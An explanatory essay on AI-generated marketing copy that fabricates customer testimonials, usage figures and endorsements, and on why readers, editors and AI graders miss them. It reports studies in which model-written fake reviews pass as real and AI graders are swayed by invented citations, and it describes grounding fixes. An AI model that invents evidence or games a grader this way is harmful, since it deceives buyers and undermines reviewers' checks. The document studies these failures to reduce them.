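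Readers seem to rely on authority most when little is at stake for them. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, told students about a plan to make seniors pass a comprehensive exam. Students who thought the exam might start the next year responded mainly to the quality of the arguments. Those who thought it was ten years away responded more to the source, which was either a high-school class or a commission led by a Princeton professor. Someone skimming a page about a scheduling app is probably more like the second group.

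Robert Cialdini's book *Influence* (1984) made social proof a standard idea in marketing, but the effect of social proof varies. For *A Room with a Viewpoint* (2008), Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius left cards in hotel bathrooms asking guests to reuse their towels. About 44% of guests complied when the card said that most other guests reused theirs, compared with 35% when it appealed to the environment. Bohner and Schlüter ran a similar test in two German hotels for *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited* (2014). They found that the social message worked no better than the environmental one, although both worked better than no card. An invented customer count may likewise add little to a page that already makes a good case for the product.

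### Exact numbers and round ones

In *It Seems Factual, But Is It?*, Schindler and Yalch found that people think an exact figure in an advertisement, such as 11 years, is less likely to be an estimate than a round one, such as 10 years. Even people who were sceptical of advertising made this assumption.

Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, studied the units used in estimates instead. They asked 267 people to imagine that a car dealership had estimated how long a repair would take. Another 90 students read an announcement about a construction project. Participants then gave the earliest and latest dates they thought the work might finish. A narrower range means they took the estimate to be more precise.

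| Stated duration | Average range between earliest and latest dates |
| --- | --- |
| Repair, "1 month" | 24.8 days |
| Repair, "30 days" | 20.6 days |
| Repair, "31 days" | 20.3 days |
| Construction, "1 year" | 140 days |
| Construction, "12 months" | 105 days |
| Construction, "52 weeks" | 84 days |

The same estimate seemed more precise when it was given in smaller units. But "31 days" did no better than "30 days", so using a less round number made almost no difference in this case. In a later study, participants also thought that products were more likely to perform as promised when the promise was expressed in smaller units, and they chose products accordingly.

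Zhang and Schwarz explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners assume that speakers say what they know and are no more precise than their knowledge allows. The effect disappeared when participants had reason to doubt the speaker's knowledge or honesty. The assumption is reasonable with most human speakers, but a language model can write "37%" as easily as "about a third", whether or not anyone has measured the figure.

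Other research complicates the advice to use exact figures. *Is the devil in the details?*, which reports four experiments on environmental advertising, found that precise numbers made a company seem more competent to less sceptical consumers but had less effect on highly sceptical ones. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Consumers Prefer Round Numbers Even When the Specific Number Is Better News* (2020) describes research by Gaurav Jain suggesting that people would probably think less of a vaccine described as 91.27% effective than of one described as 90% effective. *The Effect of Number Type on Product Naturalness Claim Credibility* (Li and Pandelaere, 2025) found that consumers can associate both precise and round numbers with a natural product.

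These results may be compatible, because a number can seem both more factual and less impressive. They also measure different things, so none of them shows how much "37%" helps a page like Hourfold's. And many invented figures are round. The landing page for Mayasura, the brand-building tool with no users, claimed "10,000+ brands" and "1,000,000+ visitors", so exactness can't be what makes those figures believable.

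### Details that should make a story less likely

Each detail added to a story is one more thing that has to be true. If A is "Hourfold has a happy customer" and B is "she is an operations manager at a dental practice", then:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A)

People often judge a more detailed story to be more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda who had been a politically active student. They then asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which fitted their picture of Linda, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

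Readers also have a sensible reason to trust detail in a testimonial. Someone who used the app can easily recall what changed, while a liar has to make something up and risks getting it wrong. Meng and colleagues cite research in which people often found detailed or specific reviews more credible. But detail is a useful cue only when it takes more effort to invent than to remember, and a language model invents it with little effort, as when it supplies Maria Jensen's job, employer and free Mondays in the same sentence as her name.

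### Fake reviews that passed as real

For their own experiments, Meng and colleagues first analysed 1,000 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Most were short and casual, and misspellings were common. The researchers then gave OpenAI's o1 model detailed product information and told it to imitate this style, with varied lengths, some slang and about five mistakes for every ten reviews. They also told it to include hints of personal memory, especially in complaints about breakage or delivery.

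They then mixed 25 of these reviews with 25 real ones and asked 288 UK adults to imagine working in Amazon's quality assurance department and judge which were real. Seven language models did the same task three times each. The table shows how often people and four of the models labelled each kind of review as real.

| Judge | Real reviews called real | Fake reviews called real |
| --- | --- | --- |
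| People | 65.8% | 64.2% |
| ChatGPT-o1 | 100% | 98.7% |
| Grok-3 | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 89.3% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7% | 69.3% |

People trying to tell real reviews from AI-written ones were right 50.8% of the time, which is about chance. Their average confidence was 67 out of 100, but participants who were more confident or more familiar with language models were no more accurate. None of the seven models tested got more than half of the reviews right, and the model that had written the fakes recognised only one of them in 75 attempts.

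People tended to distrust very positive reviews, which made them more accurate on highly rated fakes (r = 0.75 between rating and accuracy) but less accurate on highly rated real reviews (r = −0.72). They often suspected the wrong reviews, because the real ones in this sample had a higher average rating than the fakes (4.4 stars against 3.9). The models were more accurate on longer real reviews and less accurate on longer fakes, which is consistent with treating length as a sign of authenticity.

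The researchers designed the fakes to pass as real, which made them harder to spot than ordinary AI-written testimonials. A model writing a landing page usually produces polished, wholly positive quotes, which people might doubt more often. But the test was also easier in that participants knew some of the reviews were fake and had no other task, while a shopper is thinking about the product. The test was small, with 25 fakes from a single model.

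### Why a typical testimonial looks real

Meng and colleagues cite research suggesting that people judge authenticity by how well something fits their idea of what real things are like. A language model builds a testimonial from the words and details that appear most often in testimonials, so the result tends to fit that idea well.

An invented testimonial may fit the copy better than a real one, because customers ramble, misspell words and praise features that the seller doesn't care about. Jakesch and others, as described by Meng and colleagues, found that people associated first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family with human writing. A model can supply all of these and so produce text that readers find "more human than human".

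The effect on a reader can be put as a calculation:

odds that the quote is real, after reading = odds before reading × P(quote like this | real customer) / P(quote like this | no customer)

If invented quotes have the same features as real ones, readers can't tell from the text whether a quote is real. The review experiment came close to this. People judged 65.8% of real reviews and 64.2% of fake ones to be real. Since half the reviews were real, a review that someone judged real had a 50.6% chance of being real, compared with 50% for a review picked at random.

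Readers then have to rely on what they already believed about the seller. Most people probably assume that a business wouldn't invent a customer. They may be right about most sites, but the same assumption makes them less likely to question invented customers on the others.

### More claims, whether or not they are true

Large experiments on political persuasion suggest that the number of claims also matters. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes conversations in which language models tried to change the minds of nearly 77,000 UK adults on a policy issue. The researchers gave the models different instructions and counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation (claim density).

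Models were most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence. This instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when a model was told simply to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.30 points.

The same instruction could make the models less accurate. Given that instruction, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. Under other prompts it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation therefore rose from about two to at least nine.

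The false claims don't seem to have been especially persuasive, though. When the researchers told another model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. This suggests that the falsehoods were mostly a by-product of making more claims.

In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours and could earn cash bonuses. The models' replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and were no more persuasive than debaters who had since had extra coaching.

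Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants also had little sense of who was misleading them, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with their feeling that the other side had lied or made things up.

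Claim density probably isn't the whole explanation. Judging by the reported increase after coaching, the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as models that made 12. They may have chosen better arguments, or the number of claims may correlate with something else that persuades.

### From political conversations to sales copy

Visitors to a landing page can read it but can't ask it questions. Similarly, some participants in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues only read a 200-word persuasive message. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the message moved opinions by about 7 points, so written text can persuade people without any exchange.

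At 0.30 points per claim, the four fabricated claims on the Hourfold page would still add only 1.2 points. This assumes that a customer quote persuades readers as much as a fact about immigration or tax does, which nobody has shown.

A change of opinion may not lead to a purchase, either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most.

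The study of expert persuaders included a test with real money. Participants talked with either a model or a professional canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the model, which had instructions to explain what donations achieve, raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The lack of a lasting effect would matter to a campaign that needs continued support, but a seller may need only one purchase.

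*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is the study closest to an ordinary sale. Its 2,012 participants chose an eBook using either a search engine or an AI agent, and the researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time with the agent and 22.4% with search. This shows that a model can steer shoppers, but not that it does so through invented evidence, since an agent can also steer them by choosing which books to recommend.

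Readers of sales copy probably also respond to apparent evidence and rarely penalise false claims that they can't check, but the size of the effect doesn't carry over. El and Zou's experiment did use written sales pitches, and more appealing writing probably explained most of the trained model's success with human readers.

### Readers who have seen it all before

Readers who have seen many smiling customers and pages "trusted by thousands" might discount such claims, and some research supports this view. Meng and colleagues describe a "scepticism bias" against reviews that seem too good to be true, and cite earlier studies suggesting that AI-generated reviews can reduce trust and willingness to book a hotel. In Zhang and Schwarz's experiments, precise-sounding estimates lost their benefit when participants doubted the speaker.

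Knowing that AI wrote something doesn't reliably make readers doubt it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a persuasive chatbot. Some saw no notice, some saw a prominent AI label, and others saw the label plus the chatbot's instructions and its aim of persuading them.

| Notice | Average shift in opinion |
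| --- | --- |
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label may have failed because people already knew what it disclosed. At least 98% of participants in every group knew that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite a study in which labelling written messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. In Salvi and colleagues' study, "Sponsored" labels made no significant difference to participants' choices.

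Disclosing the aim halved the chatbot's effect, but disclosure might do less on a landing page, where everyone knows that the seller wants to sell. An invented testimonial is an exception because it presents the seller's own claim as an independent customer's opinion, so a notice that no customer said it would tell readers something new. None of these experiments tested such a notice, and a seller willing to print one would have little reason to keep the testimonial.

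General suspicion also hurts honest sellers. People in the review experiment were more likely to reject a real review if it was enthusiastic, so readers may doubt a business's delighted customer as much as they would doubt Maria Jensen.

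## Why do editors and automated graders let them through?

A reviewer of the Hourfold page can ask for the customer list or email Maria Jensen before the page goes live, which its readers can't do. Invented claims still get through, partly because checking them takes much longer than generating them, and partly because there are no records of an invented customer to look up. AI graders are fast enough to read every page, but a grader that sees only the copy can't tell an invented quote from a real one.

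### Searching for someone who may not exist

An invented customer is harder to check than a wrong date, which an editor can usually correct by looking it up. An editor who searches for Maria Jensen of Alder Dental and finds nothing learns very little, because many real operations managers at small dental practices have no web presence.

Suppose 90% of the quotes an editor receives come from real customers, and a web search fails to find half of the real customers and 95% of the invented ones (the other 5% happen to share a name and job with a real person). Out of 1,000 quotes, the search fails for 450 real customers and 95 invented ones. A failed search raises the chance that a quote is invented from 10% to only about 17%. An editor who rejected every quote that failed the search would throw out nearly five real ones for each fake.

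The editor would do better to ask the seller for the email in which the customer gave the quote, but that takes more of the editor's time and some of the seller's.

### Twelve claims to check

Suppose Hourfold has been on sale for a year, and an editor at a marketing agency receives a new model-written landing page that makes twelve claims. The times below are rough guesses and leave out any wait for a reply.

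| Claim | Where the evidence would be | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Plans from $6 a month" | Seller's price list | 2 |
| "Syncs with Google Calendar" | The app itself | 3 |
| "ISO 27001 certified" | Seller's security certificate | 5 |
| "Trusted by 10,000 teams" | Seller's account records | 10 |
| "Saves 37% of admin time" | Seller's own study, if it ran one | 15 |
| Maria Jensen's quote | Seller's emails with her | 15 |
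| "Rated 4.8 stars" | Web: the app store | 2 |
| "Winner, Best New App" | Web: the award's organiser | 8 |
| "Managers lose 4.5 hours a week to scheduling" | Web: the original survey | 20 |
| "Recommended by productivity experts" | Nowhere, since the copy names no expert | 5 |
| "One clinic halved its missed appointments" | Nowhere, since the copy doesn't name the clinic | 5 |
| "Most teams feel calmer within a week" | Nowhere, since nobody records calm | 5 |

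An editor could check six of the claims against the seller's records or product, and three on the web. For the last three, the editor spends the five minutes finding out that there is nothing to check. Checking the page takes 95 minutes in total, which is 285 times as long as writing it if the model took 20 seconds. A human writer who had collected the evidence first could have passed it on with the draft, but here the editor has to look for it from scratch.

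An editor with only 12 minutes would probably check the price, the star rating, the calendar feature and the certificate. All four might be correct, which would make the rest of the page look reliable too. But these are the sort of facts a seller puts in a brief, so a model is less likely to have invented them than the customer quote, the 37% and the 4.5 hours. Checking those three would take 50 minutes.

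Ten such pages a day would need almost 16 hours of checking. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, argues that reviewers at overloaded institutions keep approving submissions at the same rate, but barely examine them or judge them by signals other than content, such as the submitter's reputation. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but an overloaded editor could plausibly judge copy by its polish.

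### How often do marketers publish AI errors?

In a September 2025 survey by the marketing agency NP Digital, 36.5% of marketers said that incorrect AI-generated content had already gone public, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). *AI Hallucinations, Errors, and Accuracy*, by the agency's co-founder, Neil Patel, describes the sample as 565 US digital marketers who use AI in their work, but doesn't explain how the agency recruited them.

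| Answer | Share of marketers |
| --- | --- |
| Meet AI inaccuracies several times a week | 47.1% |
| Spend one to five hours a week checking AI output | Over 70% |
| Have seen incorrect AI content go public | 36.5% |
| Have had a near miss | 39.8% |
| Have had clients or stakeholders question AI-assisted work | 57.7% |
| Feel comfortable using AI output without review | 23% |

Patel also writes that over 43% of marketers have had false information go public, which contradicts the 36.5%. The figure, 43.5%, is probably the share who mentioned completely false information when asked what kinds of errors had got through. The other common answers were brand-unsafe content and broken formatting. If only the marketers with public errors answered that question, about 16% of the whole sample knew of a published falsehood.

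NP Digital has a commercial interest in these results. Patel's article ends by offering the agency's help with "a more reliable AI workflow", and anyone who requests the full report, *AI Hallucinations, Errors & Accuracy*, must agree to receive marketing calls and texts. A second NP Digital survey, *How Often Do Free vs. Paid AI Tools Make Mistakes?* (2025), raises further doubts. About 30% of its 2,487 marketers reported daily errors, whether they used free or paid tools. But the shares for the three published answers (daily, several times a week and once a week) add up to 100%, so either every respondent met errors at least weekly or the agency left out those who didn't.

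The surveys could also understate the problem. PPC Land points out that the 36.5% covers only errors that somebody detected. Invented testimonials are among the hardest errors to detect, and the published results don't count them separately.

### Drafts that already sound finished

Editors seem to change fluent text less. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers who edited scientific abstracts made substantially fewer changes to AI-written ones. When they didn't know where the text came from, they also thought the AI-written abstracts were closer to ready and felt more confident in their edits. The difference came mainly from the text itself, including its readability, rather than their opinions of AI. Readable prose needs less editing, but readability isn't evidence that a claim is true.

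Even editors who have the source in front of them can miss errors. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 novices who wrote audio descriptions, which narrate a video's visual content for blind viewers, either from scratch or by editing AI drafts of higher or lower quality. They deleted and rewrote more of the worse drafts, but the existing wording could still anchor their edits, and some subtle inaccuracies survived. These novices could check the drafts against the video, whereas someone editing a landing page often has no comparable source.

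Even people trained in scepticism may miss an AI tool's mistakes. Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, followed five journalism students for 14 weeks as they turned news articles into short videos with an AI scriptwriting tool. The editor traced 11 of 15 major problems and 15 of 19 minor ones to the tool. The students had read, spoken and filmed the lines before she saw the videos. When she asked why they had kept odd phrases such as "a little bird told me", they usually answered, "I guess it seemed OK."

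The most common major problem was an overly positive tone that made news sound like advertising. In marketing copy, the same tone would look like good work, so an editor would have less reason to question it. The counts probably overstate the tool's faults somewhat, because the editor blamed it for any misinformation in a script it had drafted, even if a student had edited the script afterwards. Most of the problems concerned tone, length or clarity rather than invented facts.

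A short exercise can make reviewers more careful. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review an AI model's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Asking participants to identify an assumption behind one of the model's steps before they gave their final judgement reduced over-reliance more than asking what would happen if a step changed or failed, and it didn't add to their mental load. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, though, so reviewers may be poor judges of which checks work. The study tested errors in plans rather than invented evidence, but looking for assumptions suits the original Hourfold page well, because the model had assumed, without saying so, that the app had customers.

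### Whose job was it to replace the quote?

An agency writer might leave Maria Jensen's quote in a draft as a sample, expecting the client to replace it. The client might assume that the agency interviewed her. Both are behaving reasonably, but the client doesn't know that the quote came from a model, and the writer doesn't know whether Jensen is a customer. The client knows or could find out, though at a larger company the person who approves the page may not know the customers either.

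Nobody seems to have studied this handover directly. In the shoe-shop study, most participants held the person who wrote the prompts responsible, but an agency's client may never see a prompt. The newsroom's arrangement was clearer because one editor reviewed every video and decided whether to publish it.

Adding reviewers can let more invented claims through if each reviewer relies on the others. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 60% of invented claims. Two careful reviewers working independently would miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If each relaxes because of the other and catches only 20%, together they miss 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, compared with 40% for one careful reviewer alone. These figures are hypothetical, but the situation may be common, since marketers in Patel's survey most often responded to AI errors by adding another round of review.

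### AI graders and fake references

Developers often use a language model to score or compare texts because people can't read them all. These graders can show authority bias, giving a claim more credit because it appears to come from an expert or a published source. In an early demonstration from 2024, Chen and others found that fabricated citations could disrupt a grader's judgement.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how fake citations affect the verdicts of six models. Each model chose between two answers, then chose again after the researchers had added a fake citation to one of them. ChatGPT changed 33.8% of its verdicts, compared with 9.4% when it judged unchanged pairs twice. For GPT-4-Turbo the figures were 15.4% and 14.4%, so the citation made almost no difference. Fake quotes and book references influenced the graders more than fake web addresses did,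 which suggests that invented testimonials may sway them too.

More recent models still have the problem. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 500 factual questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. They added invented support to the wrong answer, such as "a 2025 study by Dr. Smith at MIT", and left the right answer plain. The table shows how often each model chose the right answer. Guessing would score about 50%.

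| Grader | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with a warning about authority bias | After critiquing its own verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

The main results don't show how the graders did on the same pairs without citations, so some errors may simply reflect hard questions. The warning may also help less in practice. The answer with citations was always wrong in this test, so a grader that distrusted all citations would have scored perfectly. On landing pages, the same distrust would count against sellers with real customers.

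Other evidence suggests that references don't always raise a grader's scores. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) added genuine references to models' answers, and GPT-4o-mini scored them no higher. It often called the references "unnecessary" and marked the answer down for them. A grader would expect testimonials on a landing page, so they seem less likely to draw that complaint. None of these experiments used marketing copy.

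Graders can also respond to labels that have nothing to do with quality. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini favoured answers labelled new over those labelled old, and answers labelled human-written over those labelled AI-written. Swapping the dates changed 16% of GPT-4o's verdicts on one dataset, but only 4% of Gemini's.

### The same page, with and without the brief

Even a grader with no authority bias would have trouble telling whether Maria Jensen's testimonial is real. Suppose there are two companies called Hourfold, one with her as a happy customer and the other with no customers. If their landing pages are identical, a grader that sees only the copy has no basis for scoring them differently. A more capable model doesn't solve this, because the text doesn't show whether she is a real customer. Web search helps a grader only as much as it helps a human editor.

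Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, ran into the same limit when they tested how citations affect models' answers. Their AI grader couldn't check whether a cited source existed, so they gave it each claim's correct label and details of the source.

For marketing copy, the brief can provide much of the missing information:

| What the brief contains | What the grader can conclude about the quote |
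| --- | --- |
| Maria Jensen's exact words | Supported, provided the brief is accurate |
| Nothing about customers | Unsupported, so someone should ask the seller |
| "We don't have any customers yet" | Contradicted |

The grader only has to compare two short texts, the brief and the copy, as a model does when it checks its own draft. This comparison also works for the three claims on the twelve-claim page that had no evidence to look up. An editor who receives the brief with the copy can make the same comparison.

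The comparison produces some false alarms, because a writer may have learned a fact by phone that isn't in the brief. It also misses any false claims that the seller put in the brief.

Giving the grader the brief may not be enough if it is told only to pick the better page. When Yin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 critique its own verdicts, it corrected only 28 of 106 mistakes. Typically, its critique identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still found no bias in the verdict because the answer was relevant to the question. A grader could similarly identify that the brief mentions no customers and still prefer the page with the quote, unless its instructions separately require the brief to support the page's claims.

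## What reduces the fabrication, and at what cost?

The easiest way to prevent fabrication is to put the facts in the brief, because a model can't stick to facts that nobody wrote down, and a grader can't check the copy against them. Sellers can also use software that ties the copy to a database, developers can change how they train and instruct their models, and the law can penalise whoever publishes the result. The best evidence is about the software, but even there nobody seems to have counted invented customers before and after its use.

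### A better brief for Hourfold

The original brief says that Hourfold has no customers, but it doesn't tell the model what to do about it. The prompts tested in *Deception at Scale* had a similar gap, and the developer of Mayasura only thought of a suitable instruction afterwards. A fuller brief, again constructed, might read:

> Write a short landing page for Hourfold, a new scheduling app that syncs with Google Calendar. It compares everyone's calendars and suggests three times when they are all free. It costs $6 a month per person. We built it after one staff meeting took us 31 emails to arrange. We launch next month, and people on the waiting list get their first month free. We have no customers, reviews, awards or usage data yet, so don't include or imply any. Use only the facts in this brief. If the page needs an important detail that isn't here, leave it out or add a note in square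 brackets.

A model that followed this brief could write:

> One meeting shouldn't take 31 emails. That's how many it once took us, so we built Hourfold. It syncs with Google Calendar, compares everyone's calendars and suggests three times when you're all free. We launch next month at $6 a month per person. Join the waiting list and your first month is free. [Add how Hourfold stores calendar data, if you want to reassure visitors.]

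| Original page | New page | What made the difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Trusted by 10,000 teams" | "We launch next month" | The ban on implying customers |
| "Saves 37% of admin time" | "31 emails" | A number the founders know |
| "Recommended by productivity experts" | Nothing | Permission to leave things out |
| Maria Jensen's quote | The founders' own story | A real experience to report |
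| "14-day free trial" | "Your first month is free" | A real offer |
| "[price]" | "$6 a month per person" | A real price |

The supplied facts probably matter as much as the ban. A model told only to invent nothing would have two product features to work with and would probably pad the page with puffery. The 31 emails can partly replace the 37% figure as a way to persuade readers, and the founders can vouch for them.

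The main drawback is the time the founders spend writing the brief, perhaps ten minutes. They also lose whatever sales the invented evidence would have brought. A placeholder can also end up on the live page, but a stray note about calendar data embarrasses the seller without deceiving anyone.

We don't know how reliably current models would follow such a brief. It also wouldn't stop a founder from including an unsupported figure, such as "10,000 teams", in the brief itself.

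### A system for writing property listings

Grounding means restricting a text's claims to facts in a supplied source. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, describes AI Realtor, which writes property descriptions from listing data. The project used about 50,000 Zillow listings covering the 30 largest US cities.

A home's listing records attributes such as price and floor area, but it usually has no field for the features used to sell it, such as a "bright room" or "convenient transportation". AI Realtor therefore uses three modules to infer which features the attributes justify.

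The grounding module gives each possible feature a strength between 0 and 1 and keeps those at 0.5 or above. To build it, the researchers had a language model organise selling points from existing descriptions into a hierarchy and label which homes had which features. They trained a neural network to predict the labels from a home's attributes, and it was right 69% of the time. Many of the features are subjective, and people agreed on them only about 60% of the time.

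One weakness that the accuracy figure doesn't show is that the labelling model was given each home's human-written description as well as its attributes. If realtors often call small flats spacious, the network can learn to do the same, so "grounded" partly means what a realtor would have said about a similar home.

The personalization module asks buyers to rate how much they care about each feature. It keeps a feature if:

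strength + c × (buyer's rating − baseline rating) ≥ 0.5

The value of c sets how much the ratings count. Suppose c is 0.1 and the evidence for a quiet street has a strength of 0.4, which is too low for the grounding module. If a buyer rates quietness two points above the baseline, the total rises to 0.6 and the feature goes to the writing model. That model also receives the home's attributes and might still leave quietness out, but the formula lets a buyer's preferences make up for weak evidence. The shopping assistant that learned to tell customers what they hoped to hear had a similar problem.

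The marketing module identifies features that are unusual locally. It retrieves the ten most similar listings, compares the home with these and with others in the same neighbourhood, zip code and city, and prompts the model to emphasise any feature that ranks in the top 30% of a group. This gives the copy a comparison supported by data. One buyer liked reading that a flat's storage was rare at its price. Another read that a home was in the "top 2% for amenities" and called it nonsense, although the system had derived the ranking from data.

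To test the system, the researchers recruited about 100 Illinois residents who knew Chicago's housing market. Each participant saw the photos and basic facts for ten homes, read two descriptions of each home, and chose the better one without knowing who or what had written it. The researchers screened participants, included pairs of nearly identical descriptions to check their attention, and paid bonuses for careful answers.

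They converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins:

predicted win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

| Writer | Elo rating | Predicted win rate against human realtors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Realtor | 1318 | 89% |
| Grounding module only | 1151 | 76% |
| Plain GPT-4o | 1052 | 65% |
| Human realtors | 947 | – |

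The last column applies the formula to the published ratings. Yang also reports a 70% win rate over human realtors. That is well below the predicted 89%, and it is the safer figure to quote. The realtors had no access to buyers' preferences, but neither did the version with only the grounding module, and buyers still preferred it. AI Realtor also won 83.3% of comparisons with human descriptions that GPT-4o had polished, so smoother prose doesn't explain its success.

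### Scoring only the facts on the list

GPT-4o checked the facts in each description by comparing any price, floor area, and bedroom or bathroom count with the listing. It scored the address and selected highlights more loosely, from 0 to 10. AI Realtor was more accurate than the human realtors on the figures and about as accurate on the address and highlights. Human checkers ranked the writers much as GPT-4o did on the figures, but not on the address and highlights.

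Some of the realtors' errors were mild. One realtor described a home as "nearly 2,000 (1,828)" square feet, which counted against the description even though it included the exact figure.

For fabrication, the more serious problem is what the score leaves out:

faithfulness = listed attributes described correctly / listed attributes mentioned

A description that gets the price and number of bedrooms right scores 100%, even if it also invents a celebrity former owner. The original Hourfold page would also score 100%, with Maria Jensen's quote still on it, if its list of facts contained only the calendar sync and the suggested meeting times. AI Realtor's result therefore shows that a model copies supplied numbers accurately, but gives little indication of how often it adds things nobody supplied.

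### 150,000 advertisements and a model to check them

*LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes MarketingFM, a system that writes search ads for an online retailer. For each search term, it retrieves product titles and descriptions and passes them to Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, which writes the ads. Another model call shortens them because headlines are limited to 30 characters.

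Retrieval can supply the wrong facts. The first version looked for products whose descriptions resembled the search term, and confused the Stanley Cup, an ice hockey trophy, with a popular brand of drinking cup. Human reviewers rejected 15% of its ads, and cited exaggerated or unsubstantiated claims for 7%. The team then switched to the products that the retailer's search page showed for each term. Reviewers rejected 2.79% of the next 150,000 ads, and over-claiming accounted for 13.92% of those rejections, or about 0.4% of all ads.

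Better retrieval probably explains much of the improvement, but the team had also changed its writing instructions in the meantime. The true share of unacceptable ads may also be higher than 2.79%. When the researchers rechecked a sample, they found that 3% of the acceptances and 29% of the rejections were wrong. If those error rates held for all the ads, nearly 5% would be unacceptable.

Because human review is slow, Liu and colleagues built an automatic checker. Fixed rules reject words such as "sale" and "discounts", and a language model then scores each ad from 0 to 5 for relevance and for whether it is too specific. They report that the checker agreed with human reviewers on 89.57% of ads, which is lower than the 97.21% agreement that accepting every ad would have produced. The published error rates show how many of the bad ads it caught.

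| What the checker used | Bad ads it passed, share of all ads | Good ads it rejected, share of all ads | Share of bad ads caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search term only | 1.53% | 35.42% | 45% |
| Product data | 1.55% | 18.61% | 44% |
| Product data and specificity, chosen thresholds | 1.53% | 8.90% | 45% |
| Product data and specificity, strict thresholds | 0.97% | 35.27% | 65% |

The last column is calculated from the others, assuming the human reviewers were correct. Giving the checker product data nearly halved the number of good ads it rejected but didn't help it catch more bad ones. Catching 65% of the bad ads meant wrongly rejecting more than a third of all ads. A retailer may tolerate this, because new ads cost almost nothing and the checker is 200 times cheaper than human review. A founder with one landing page has less to gain from the checker.

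These figures cover every reason for rejection, and nearly half of the rejected ads were irrelevant. The checker may have caught a larger or smaller share of the over-claiming ads than these figures suggest.

### Claims with paperwork attached

Large companies can also keep a library of claims they have already supported. *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Claim Advisor, a tool developed at Procter & Gamble. Marketers can use it to search legally approved claims, each linked to its technical documents, and reuse a claim for a similar product. New claims still need technical tests and legal review.

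The tool can also write new claims. Human experts wrote 30 claims, and consumers found 20% of them highly appealing. After two rounds of learning from consumers' choices, all 30 of the tool's claims were highly appealing. The tests didn't measure whether the claims were true. The company then puts the most popular candidates through scientific and legal checks, so the claims that reach the checkers are better liked but no better supported. The protection comes from this review, which small businesses rarely have.

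A model can take over part of that review. *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (Purpura, Chen and Shinde, 2026) describes a system built at the bank Capital One that selects the relevant rules from a list of 460 and checks a draft against each of those. One rule, for example, requires advertisements for a bank account to disclose its fees. To save time, the system checks only the 50 rules it selects as most relevant, which leaves an average of 11% of the applicable rules unchecked.

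Unlike a rule about fees, a rule that every customer, number and endorsement must appear in the brief would catch Maria Jensen, as long as the system also gave the checker the brief.

### Does grounded copy persuade as well?

Testing whether grounding reduces sales would require one model to write about the same products twice, once using only supplied facts and once with permission to invent. Neither of the two copywriting systems was tested this way. In the AI Realtor study, plain GPT-4o also had all of the listing's attributes, so the 266-point Elo gap between it and AI Realtor reflects the choice of facts to emphasise rather than grounding.

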